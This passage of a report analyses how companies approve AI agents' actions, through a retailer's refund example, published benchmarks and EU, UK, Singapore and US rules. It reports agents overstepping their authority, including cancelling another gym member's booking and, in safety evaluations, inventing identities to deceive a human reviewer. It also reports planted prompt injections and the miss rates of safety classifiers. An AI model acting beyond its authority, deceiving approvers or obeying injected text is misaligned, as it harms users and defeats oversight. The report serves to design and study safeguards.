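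A limit per customer doesn't protect the retailer from a false story that works on many accounts. If all 145 of its smaller daily refunds were for $500, the rule could let through $72,500 in a day. A daily cap on the agent, like the one in Uchibeke's passport, would limit the total.

Running totals also create work for the manager. After she approves a $900 refund, a $5 refund of the same customer's delivery fee will need her approval too. She could exclude refunds that a person has approved from the total, but then a customer who had just received $900 could get another $480 without her review.

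When a rule uses a running total, identical calls can get different decisions on different days. The rule is still deterministic if the total counts as an input, but the log must then record the total, or nobody can reconstruct the decision.

### Order, defaults and missing data

The $900 refund to a new card matches two lines of the rule. If the line about the amount came first, the software would send the request to the manager and never test the destination, and the manager might approve the refund. Putting denials first, then escalations, then permissions prevents this. The software could also test every line and apply the strictest result, which would make the order irrelevant. In the Open Agent Passport, the order of a policy's conditions affects only the reason recorded in the log, because every condition leads to a denial.

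"Otherwise, allow" is a dangerous default because it approves every case the rule's author did not anticipate. If the retailer starts selling in Britain, a £480 refund will pass even though it is worth more than $500, because the rule compares the numbers without converting the currency.

Missing data can have the same effect. Suppose some old orders have no payment method on record. In many databases, comparing a card with a blank value gives neither true nor false, so the test for a different card isn't met and the refund falls through to "otherwise, allow". Uchibeke's software denies calls that it can't evaluate. In the contest, 173 of the 2,419 denials were for calls with missing or malformed information.

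A safer version of the retailer's rule allows a refund only when the software has confirmed every condition:

1. If the order, amount, currency, destination or original payment method is missing, deny.
2. If the currency isn't dollars or the amount isn't above zero, deny.
3. If the destination isn't the original payment method, deny.
4. If this refund would take the customer's 30-day total above $500, escalate to the support manager.
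5. If the total would be $500 or less, allow.
6. In any other case, deny.

Without the check that the amount is above zero, a "refund" of minus $480 would lower the total and make room for another real refund. The last line covers cases such as a failure of the system that stores the totals. An escalated refund waits for the manager, so the retailer also has to decide what happens if she doesn't answer.

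### Fixed code or a model as the judge

Fixed code can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't determine whether a photograph shows a crack or a message promises compensation. A language model can evaluate such conditions, though it makes mistakes and may give different answers to the same question.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared both kinds of check on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The agent had to refuse a forbidden change in 24 tasks and complete a permitted one in the other 26. The figures are averages over four runs.

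| Check on the agent | Forbidden-change tasks handled correctly | Permitted-change tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard, fixed code | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard, a model that checks each change | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide, a model that follows the whole procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% |

Fixed code made the agent better at refusing, but the agent completed only half as many permitted changes. Some of that drop may be variation between runs, because the share of permitted changes completed in all four runs was 19.2 per cent both with ToolGuard and without any check. PolicyGuide is also Kang and colleagues' own system. The comparison covers one set of code checks in one industry, so it doesn't show that fixed code is generally worse, but it does show that a company should count both the harmful and the legitimate work a rule blocks.

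Kang and colleagues also point out that checking a call can be too late if the agent has already skipped a step. If the retailer's agent must verify a customer's identity before discussing her order, a check on the refund won't undo an earlier message that disclosed her address. The retailer would also need a rule on messages.

### MetaPermit

A company can also divide the work, with a model describing the call and fixed rules making the decision. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, published such a design in September. For each call, the model chooses from fixed answers to five questions:

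- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the request directly, prepare for it, merely support it, or have nothing to do with it?
- Do the arguments fit the request?

Nine ordered rules then allow or deny the call. In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but an attacker, Eve, has planted a note among the transactions telling the agent to pay her instead. If the agent proposes paying Eve, the model should classify the request as clear and the transfer tool as directly serving it, but the recipient as not fitting. A rule denies every call whose arguments don't fit. The payment to Bob passes that rule, and a later one allows it.

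The answers can combine in 96 ways (2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2), and the rules allow only 8 of them. A company can therefore review every possible outcome in advance, which it can't do when a model outputs "allow" or "deny" directly. If the model's output is invalid, the software denies the call.

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 26.49 per cent to zero, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 62.37 to 50.13 per cent. With MiniMax-M2.7, successful attacks fell from 2.85 to 0.08 per cent, and completed tasks from 62.77 to 53.92 per cent. Completion fell much further on the benchmark's shopping tasks, from 45.11 to 9.33 per cent with Qwen3-235B.

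Fixed rules also don't make the whole system consistent, because the model's answers can still vary. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for 42 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for a model that decided directly. The other queries received both "allow" and "deny" at least once, although on average 90 per cent of a query's runs agreed with its most common result.

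MetaPermit also assumes that the user's request is legitimate. If a customer in the retailer's support chat asks for $480 on a new card, using that card matches her request. MetaPermit could prevent the agent from departing from the request, but the retailer would still need its own check of the payment method.

The same division of work could help with the 400 external messages that the retailer's agent sends each day. A model could check whether each message promises money, answering only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and a fixed rule could escalate every message that doesn't get a "no". MetaPermit, which has no escalation option, denies ambiguous, high-risk calls and tells the agent to clarify the request with the user.

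### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode applies explicit rules first, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tools that can't change anything run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder and calls that match a user's narrow permission rules. All other calls go to a model that classifies them in two stages. A fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews only the calls that the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so text hidden in a web page can't reach it directly.

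By August 2026 Anthropic had added "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The classifier is designed never to approve these. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Anthropic's published error rates depend heavily on what it measured.

| Date | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
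| Earlier in 2026 | 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| Earlier in 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with human testers | Missed 11% |
| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | Missed 7% |

The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant to an approval system because it comes from agents that overstepped in real work. It is also the least precise, because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

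In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a clerk who tells the retailer's agent to "sort out her order" hasn't approved a $900 refund. A test that requires an approval record is safer than one that relies on a model's interpretation of the conversation.

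### Leaving the agent to decide when to ask

Instead of writing rules, a company could tell its agent to ask when in doubt. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026) tested how well models judge when to ask. It has 156 short scenarios, including 48 matched pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a file to the Trash or to delete it permanently.

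Ten models first judged a proposed action in each scenario, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging. The rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 32.5 to 20.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 19.2 to 15.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models could ask at any time during the tasks. However, the experiment doesn't identify the cause of the drop, because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the tasks neither showed a proposed action nor mentioned permission.

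When an agent asked, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then made the call after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but after only a third of questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or tomorrow?" An approval request should therefore cover one decision that the approver can settle with the available answers.

The three models Pochampally tested did much better with explicit rules, reaching 97.3 to 100 per cent balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy when they should act and when they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. On 17 decisions adapted from simulated retail tasks, the models never attempted an unauthorised action.

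These results support giving the agent the refund rule in writing, since it will then propose fewer calls that the software has to stop. They don't justify removing the software, because the tests used short, artificial cases in which nobody tried to talk the model out of the rule. The wider benchmark is also artificial. Three computer-science students supplied the human judgements, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility changed more than the intended feature.

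*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under more realistic pressure. Its 286 tasks were built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and each task left the unauthorised action technically possible. In one task, the user lets the agent read a forum to diagnose an error, and the agent posts a reply containing the user's sensitive code.

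Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs across four models, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the model and its set-up. The tasks came from known failures, so this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under malicious instructions (17.6 per cent), so a filter for malicious text would miss much of the problem.

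Zhang and colleagues report an association between asking and overstepping: agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. Asking may have prevented some unauthorised actions, since the simulated user refused any unauthorised proposal, but agents may also ask more in tasks where they are less likely to overstep.

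### A rule is approval given in advance

The support manager who signs the refund rule is approving every future refund that meets it, so whoever signs a rule needs the same authority as someone who approves those refunds one at a time. An engineer may write the code, but the manager sets the $500 limit. If a clerk with a $100 limit later asks the agent for a $480 refund, the refund is authorised under the manager's limit, not the clerk's.

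People readily give themselves broad approvals. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost the same things. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. Staff at the retailer could accumulate similar exceptions if anyone who was refused could add one.

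Every rule, and every change to it, needs a named owner who answers for what it allows. The log should record which version of the rule was behind each decision, so that investigators can see who approved that version. If the owner leaves, somebody with the same authority has to take over the rule or withdraw it, because otherwise the agent will keep spending money on the authority of a person who no longer works there.

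The owner should also see the rule tested before it takes effect. One possible method is to use matched pairs of scenarios, as Pochampally did. In that study, a simple keyword rule, written with knowledge of the scenarios, agreed with the human judgements more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A rule can therefore score well overall without taking account of the facts that matter. The retailer can test its own rule by starting with a refund that the rule should allow and changing one fact at a time.

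| Change to the refund | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|
| From $500 to $501 | Allow | Escalate |
| From the original card to a new one | Allow | Deny |
| From the customer's first $480 refund to her second | Allow | Escalate |
| From a recorded payment method to a blank | Allow | Deny |

It can then run the new version on last month's refunds, without paying any of them, and list the decisions that change. If the manager proposes raising the limit to $1,000, the list will show her which refunds she would no longer have seen. In PolicyGuide, Kang and colleagues also checked procedures before finalising them for use. A model drew up the procedures from the written policy, software checked them, and the researchers then compared them with the policy.

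Finally, each rule needs an expiry date. A higher limit for returns in January can become permanent if nobody has to renew it, and any rule can become outdated as prices and methods of fraud change. When the refund rule expires, the software should escalate refunds to the manager instead of allowing them. She would then receive up to 150 requests a day, or five hours' work at two minutes each, so the retailer should remind her to review the rule several weeks before it expires.

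## Comparing and combining the three methods

If its refund rule expired, the retailer would have to decide whether confirming 150 refunds a day was worth the support manager's time. Role-based authorisation and conditional rules would take less of that time, but they lead to different mistakes.

| | Role-based authorisation | In-workflow confirmation | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | When somebody assigns the role, often months earlier | When the agent proposes the action | When the owner signs the rule |
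| Information used | The roles of the user and the agent, and the operation | The request, its evidence and whatever else the approver knows | The facts that the rule tests |
| Delay | Negligible | Seconds to days | Negligible, unless a model has to evaluate a condition |
| Human effort | Assigning roles and removing old ones | Reviewing every request | Writing, testing and renewing the rule |
| Typical error | Allowing a harmful action that falls within the role | Approving an action without noticing the harm | Allowing a case that the author didn't foresee |
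| Who answers for a mistake | Whoever assigned the role or its permissions | The named approver | The rule's owner |

A mistake in a role or rule repeats until somebody corrects it, whereas a tired manager asked to confirm each refund may approve one bad refund and refuse the next. The repeated mistake can do far more damage, but a single correction stops it.

Only confirmation has a delay that depends on when somebody answers, and a company can limit that delay. Developers can set a time limit in AWS Step Functions, a tool for running workflows. When the time runs out, the software can notify a second reviewer, pass the request to management or fall back to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action.

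When a retailer combines the methods, one refund can depend on the person who assigned the role, the owner of the rule and the approver. IMDA warns that accountability becomes diffuse when several parties are involved in an agent. To prevent this, the retailer's log should record whether a rule or a person allowed each call.

### What review costs

The cost of an approval arrangement has two main parts:

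cost = review cost + expected loss from uncaught errors

For n requests of one kind, let c be the cost of a review, p the share of requests that are wrong, L the average loss from a wrong one and d the share of wrong requests that reviewers catch. Then:

cost = (n × c) + (n × p × L × (1 − d))

Without review, c and d are both zero.

Suppose that 145 of the retailer's daily refunds are small and 5 are large. One per cent of the small refunds are wrong, and each error costs $40. Five per cent of the large ones are wrong, and each error costs $800. A review takes one minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour, so it costs $0.50. These figures are illustrative. With no review, the expected daily loss is $58 on small refunds (145 × 0.01 × $40) and $200 on large ones (5 × 0.05 × $800), or $258 in total.

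| Refunds reviewed | Review cost per day | Total cost if reviewers catch 50% of errors | Total cost if they catch 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $258 | $258 |
| All 150 | $75 | $204 | $297 |
| Only the 5 large ones | $2.50 | $160.50 | $232.50 |

The 14 per cent is close to the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. If its reviewers caught bad refunds at that rate, the retailer would lose more by reviewing every refund than by reviewing none. Reviewing only the large refunds is the cheapest choice in both columns.

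A review pays for itself if p × L × d is greater than c. For a small refund, p × L is $0.40, so a $0.50 review loses money even if the reviewer catches every error. For a large refund, p × L is $40, so the same review pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than 1.25 per cent of errors.

The same inequality gives the refund amount above which review is worthwhile. Suppose 1 per cent of refunds are wrong, whatever their size, and each review costs $0.50. Review is then worthwhile above $100 if reviewers catch half the errors, but only above about $357 if they catch 14 per cent. A company whose reviewers catch few errors should therefore send them fewer requests or improve the reviews.

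Longer reviews can save money on large refunds. A five-minute review would cost $2.50 instead of $0.50. If the extra time raised the share of errors caught from 14 to 50 per cent, the total cost of reviewing only the large refunds would fall from $232.50 to $170.50 a day. For small refunds, the longer review would not be worth the cost. A rule that stopped half of the wrong small refunds would save $29 a day, minus the cost of writing and maintaining it.

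### What the formula leaves out

Review makes customers wait, and some will write again to ask where their money is. Reviewers also turn down good requests. In Yan's experiment, participants who were shown every action blocked 5.9 per cent of the necessary ones. At that rate, the retailer would wrongly refuse about nine refunds a day if it reviewed them all. Both problems strengthen the case for issuing small refunds without review.

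The case for reviewing only large refunds is weaker if review also deters undeserved requests. The formula treats the share of wrong requests as fixed, but people may ask for more refunds they don't deserve once they learn that nobody checks the small ones. If the share of wrong small refunds rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected loss on them would double to $116. Reviewing only the large refunds would then cost $218.50 a day, even with reviewers who catch half the errors, compared with $204 for reviewing everything if that kept the share at 1 per cent.

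Rare catastrophes are harder to include in this calculation. Suppose a wrong grant of access could expose every customer's data and cost the retailer $5 million. The expected loss is $50 a grant if that happens once in 100,000 grants, and $500 if it happens once in 10,000. The retailer can't learn the true rate from experience, because at two grants a day it would take nearly 14 years to make 10,000. An average also obscures the risk that a single $5 million loss might close the company, even though it could absorb $58 a day indefinitely.

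The retailer doesn't need a precise estimate for such calls. Spending five minutes on each of its 14 large refunds, deletions, production changes and grants of access would cost $35 a day.

### GitLab: the role and the action select the mode

GitLab's tool governance combines roles with confirmation. The user's role and the type of action (read, write or delete) determine which of three modes applies. "Always Allow" runs the tool without confirmation. "Always Ask" pauses the agent and shows the user the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent.

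GitLab also controls who can change the modes. The owner of a group of projects sets rules for the whole group. A project's maintainer can set rules for that project, but those rules must be at least as strict as the group's. If the retailer kept its website's code in GitLab, the maintainer of the checkout page could change "ask" to "deny" but not to "allow". Group rules override GitLab's defaults, so the group's owner could let delete tools run without a prompt.

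The modes don't depend on a call's arguments, so a similar scheme at the retailer would treat a $40 refund and a $900 refund alike. Either the manager would review all 150 refunds or the agent would issue them all without review.

Rejecting a tool call in GitLab stops only that call. The agent is told about the rejection and may try another approach. If that approach uses a tool set to "Always Allow", the user won't get a second prompt.

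### Singapore's framework for financial agents

A framework from Singapore puts more weight on the facts of each action. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with banks and technology companies. It covers agents that make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit, and places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations.

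The agent's proposal travels in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that process it:

1. Agent identity matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other check begins.
2. The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which come from its own policies, regulation, the terms of its products and the user's instructions.
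3. The disposition engine tests the action against those rules and returns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
4. The audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

"Observe" has no counterpart in the retailer's rule. Fintech News Singapore explains that the action goes ahead, but the software flags it for monitoring. This suits actions where mistakes would do little harm and can be corrected. It would be a poor choice for an email containing a customer's address, because the recipient would have the address before anyone checked.

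*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that guide the choice of outcome. For each one, the table adds an example from the retailer in which that factor would favour sending the call to a person.

| Factor | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | A refund that the retailer could recover only with the recipient's help |
| Financial materiality | A refund of $900 instead of $40 |
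| Severity of the impact on the customer | Erasing an account that the customer still uses |
| Regulatory sensitivity | Deleting a record that the company may have to keep by law |
| Novelty or anomaly | The agent's first request to change a supplier's bank details |

Each institution sets its own thresholds, so two banks could follow the framework and escalate very different payments. Boksic points out that a company can't tell whether an action is novel without a record of normal behaviour. His employer, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but his point still holds. The retailer can't recognise an unusual number of order lookups until it knows how many a support chat normally takes.

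SAFR also criticises how companies now escalate decisions. Boksic quotes its description of a typical escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. SAFR requires the log to include the envelope, the authority behind the action, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time spent at each stage. The retailer could use those times to identify a manager who approves $900 refunds in two seconds.

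An agent manipulated by hidden instructions can submit an envelope that gives a false but consistent account of its actions. Boksic suggests comparing the envelope with a separate record of the agent's requests to other systems. An institution can also apply SAFR through a gateway that intercepts those requests, instead of having the agent produce the record itself.

Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Visa, the insurer Manulife and others. These examples show where firms have applied the framework, but do not measure how many harmful actions it stopped.

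When an action runs automatically, the checkpoint is weaker than approval by two people, because a second person can notice something odd about a payment that the coded rules don't cover. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary on the framework, is therefore too generous in these cases when it calls the checkpoint the machine-speed equivalent of two-person approval. Charltons Quantum also expects the regulator's inspectors to ask firms about SAFR eventually, whatever its formal status today.

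### Role, then rule, then person

Both designs settle as much as possible before involving a person. Together with the cost formula, they suggest an order in which the retailer could run its own checks.

Roles set the outer limit on what the agent can do. The software can check them without any details of the particular case, and it blocks any call outside the limit, however persuasive the request. The limit has to include everything the agent may do with somebody's approval. Otherwise the software would refuse the $900 refund before it reached the manager.

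Within that limit, rules settle the cases that their owner can decide in advance from facts that software can check. For example, a rule can approve a $40 refund to the original card, partly because a review would cost more than it saved, and reject a refund to any other card.

Confirmation is for the remaining calls, where a mistake would be expensive and a person can find out something that the software can't. The manager, for example, can look at the photograph of the coffee machine, ring the courier or remember that the same customer sent a similar photograph in March. An approver who has only the facts that the rule has already tested adds little except delay.

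| Proposed call in a support chat | Role | Rule | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the neighbour's order | Outside the limit | Not tested | Not asked |
| Refund $900 to a new card | Within the limit | Deny | Not asked |
| Refund $40 to the original card | Within the limit | Allow | Not asked |
| Refund $900 to the original card | Within the limit | Escalate | The support manager decides |

In logical form, a call runs if:

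the role permits it AND no rule denies it AND (a rule allows it OR a person approves it)

Because of where the brackets are, a person's approval can replace a rule's permission, but it can't override a rule's denial or extend the role. If the manager thinks a denial is wrong, she has to get the rule changed or use a procedure outside the agent.

### Gaps between the layers

Three layers can make a company feel safer than it is, because they divide the work and mostly don't check each other. The "OR" in the formula means that each call must either meet a rule's conditions or get a person's approval, but not both. When the rule allows a $480 refund for a coffee grinder that works perfectly, the manager never sees it, so she can't catch the mistake.

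For its riskiest calls, the retailer could require both checks instead of either one. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the testers and the classifier, slightly more than the roughly 100 expected if their misses were unrelated. The testers added little mainly because they caught few commands.

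A system can also fail to enforce an intended rule. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes how a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and couldn't undo the cancellation. The gym presumably never meant to let members cancel one another's places, but its booking system didn't check whether they were entitled to.

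GitLab's defaults may leave a similar opening, because a tool that nobody has configured might run without approval. The defaults are stricter when the governance service keeps failing, since the agent then gets no tools at all.

An agent with enough access can make separate layers of control useless. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns of agents that can create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment, and reports an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same movement of money. Agents can also try to deceive the people who approve their actions. SC Media reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the most serious, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it.

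These cases call for better enforcement, and dropping a layer wouldn't have prevented any of them. The retailer can look for gaps by sending forbidden calls straight to a test copy of its payment system, bypassing the agent and the software around it. If the refund to a strange card goes through, the rule exists only in the outer software, and calls that reach the payment system by any other route avoid it. The retailer can then switch off one layer at a time in the test copy and record which harmful calls get through, because a layer is either redundant or broken if switching it off changes nothing.

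### Old judgements in new cases

A rule reflects its owner's judgement on the day she signed it. The retailer's $500 limit may have made sense when most large refunds were for coffee machines, but less sense after thieves discovered that the agent accepts any photograph of a cracked kettle. A manager who reviewed every refund might notice the same crack in ten photographs. Under the sequence, she saves time by seeing only the large refunds, but she loses the chance to learn from the small ones that the rule no longer works.

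When a rule expires, somebody has to review it, and she needs evidence to do so. Complaints provide some, because customers who are wrongly denied refunds usually complain, but customers who receive money they weren't owed have no reason to. The 1 per cent figure for wrong small refunds would therefore become out of date without anyone noticing, even though the case for leaving those refunds unreviewed depends on it.

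To remedy this, the software could use SAFR's "observe" outcome in the month before the rule comes up for renewal. It would flag ten small refunds a day at random and let them go ahead, and somebody would spend five minutes checking each one afterwards, at a cost of $25 a day. If 1 per cent of small refunds are still wrong, the month's 300 checks should include about three wrong refunds, compared with about nine if the share has risen to 3 per cent. If the true share were still 1 per cent, a thorough checker would find nine or more in fewer than one in 200 such months, so finding that many would be a good reason to change the rule before renewing it.

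## What law and regulators require of the approver

The retailer can choose between roles, confirmation and rules for most of its agent's calls based on cost and risk, but the law requires a person to take part in some decisions. Depending on the law, that person must be named, competent or simply able to oversee the system. Regulators also publish non-binding guidance, such as Singapore's two frameworks, which often recommends more than the law requires.

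The legal duties matter most when an agent makes decisions about people. Suppose the example retailer starts letting customers pay in instalments, and its agent assesses whether each applicant can afford the payments.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main human oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so these duties cover an agent only if it meets the same high-risk tests as any other AI system. For stand-alone software, those tests depend on the field of use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.

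Most office agents do other work and are not high-risk systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The retailer's agent can send parcel updates and issue refunds without becoming high-risk, but it would probably become high-risk if it assessed customers for credit. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a company that connects a document summariser to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Whoever approves changes to an agent should therefore check whether its new work falls in one of these fields.

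The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

Article 14 of the Act concerns the design of the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

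- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The list in Article 14 doesn't include approving each action in advance. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, so a company might need in-workflow confirmation for one system and only monitoring and a stop button for another. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, given how often reviewers in the experiments missed harmful actions.

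Article 14(5) requires checks by two people only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from features such as their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If the retailer's shop cameras matched a visitor with a list of known thieves, two people would have to confirm the match before staff approached her, assuming the law allowed such cameras. EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate.

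The provision is therefore not a general rule that two people must approve risky actions, and it doesn't cover payments or deletions. It also doesn't require separation of duties, because the Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. The article doesn't require a separate named approver for each kind of action, but a company can't show that its overseers are competent unless it knows who they are. IAPP warns that companies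 often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart might show that the retailer has a credit manager, but not that she knows how the agent assesses applicants or has time to check it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers refusing someone credit but not notifying a customer that a parcel is late. A refused refund is harder to classify because the customer may have a legal right to the money.

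The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let her obtain human intervention and contest the decision, so even a lawful automated decision may need a reviewer afterwards.

Having an employee click "approve" on every decision may not take a company outside Article 22, given the leading ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In that case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had produced the score automatically, and the bank had made the final decision. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly"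 on its score. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected invokes it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from the French data protection authority (CNIL) and the country's AI and digital council (CIANum), applies this reasoning to agents. It takes the ruling to mean that human intervention must be real and must influence the final decision, so a purely formal or automatic sign-off is not enough. This extends the ruling, because the court was deciding whether a score counted as a decision, not how thoroughly a reviewer must check one. The extension is still sensible, since an employee who follows every recommendation has no more influence than a bank that follows every score.

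Suppose a clerk at the retailer confirms every refusal the agent recommends. This doesn't prove that she is careless, but the retailer would find it hard to show that she makes the decisions. Better evidence would include a record of the applicant's finances as she saw them, the time she spent, and cases in which she accepted someone the agent had recommended refusing.

In a note, CNIL and CIANum suggest classifying an agent's actions on each connected service by risk and requiring human intervention before the riskier ones. They also suggest letting users choose which actions need their own approval. Such approval would protect users from their own agents, but it wouldn't help someone applying to a retailer for credit, who needs somebody there with the power to accept her application. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes the note as exploratory rather than prescriptive. EU guidelines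 on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact are due by the end of 2026.

Spain's data protection authority warns in its guidance on agents that oversight can fail if the people responsible for it lack resources, training, clear roles or incentives, according to a summary by Alston & Bird. Article 26 of the AI Act sets similar conditions for high-risk systems, but the Spanish guidance isn't limited to those systems.

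### The United Kingdom's different rule

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A British retailer therefore has more freedom to let software refuse credit, but strict limits remain on using especially sensitive data, such as health records.

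The new rules apply to significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has published draft guidance on them for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the practical test for employers as whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that companies apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

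A standing rule is unlikely to pass this test, even if a manager has signed it. The parallel British provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision". A manager who approved a credit threshold in March takes no part in refusing a particular applicant in October.

### Named supervisors in US brokerage firms

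FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, requires each firm under Rule 3110 to designate registered principals, who are qualified supervisors, with authority over each type of business that requires registration. The firm must also assign each registered employee to a supervisor and keep a record of the supervisors' names. The rule therefore requires supervisors to be both named and competent, which neither the AI Act nor the GDPR does.

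FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers AI agents as a new topic. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* lists the risks FINRA identified, including agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit. FINRA also noted that its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping can apply to the use of generative AI.

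Law firms differ in how much they read into this. DLA Piper (2025) infers that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or modified quality testing when a firm uses generative AI. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a firm's duties change materially once an AI system can take action. FINRA was still gathering information. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports on a post in which a FINRA executive asked firms to explain how they were approaching agents.

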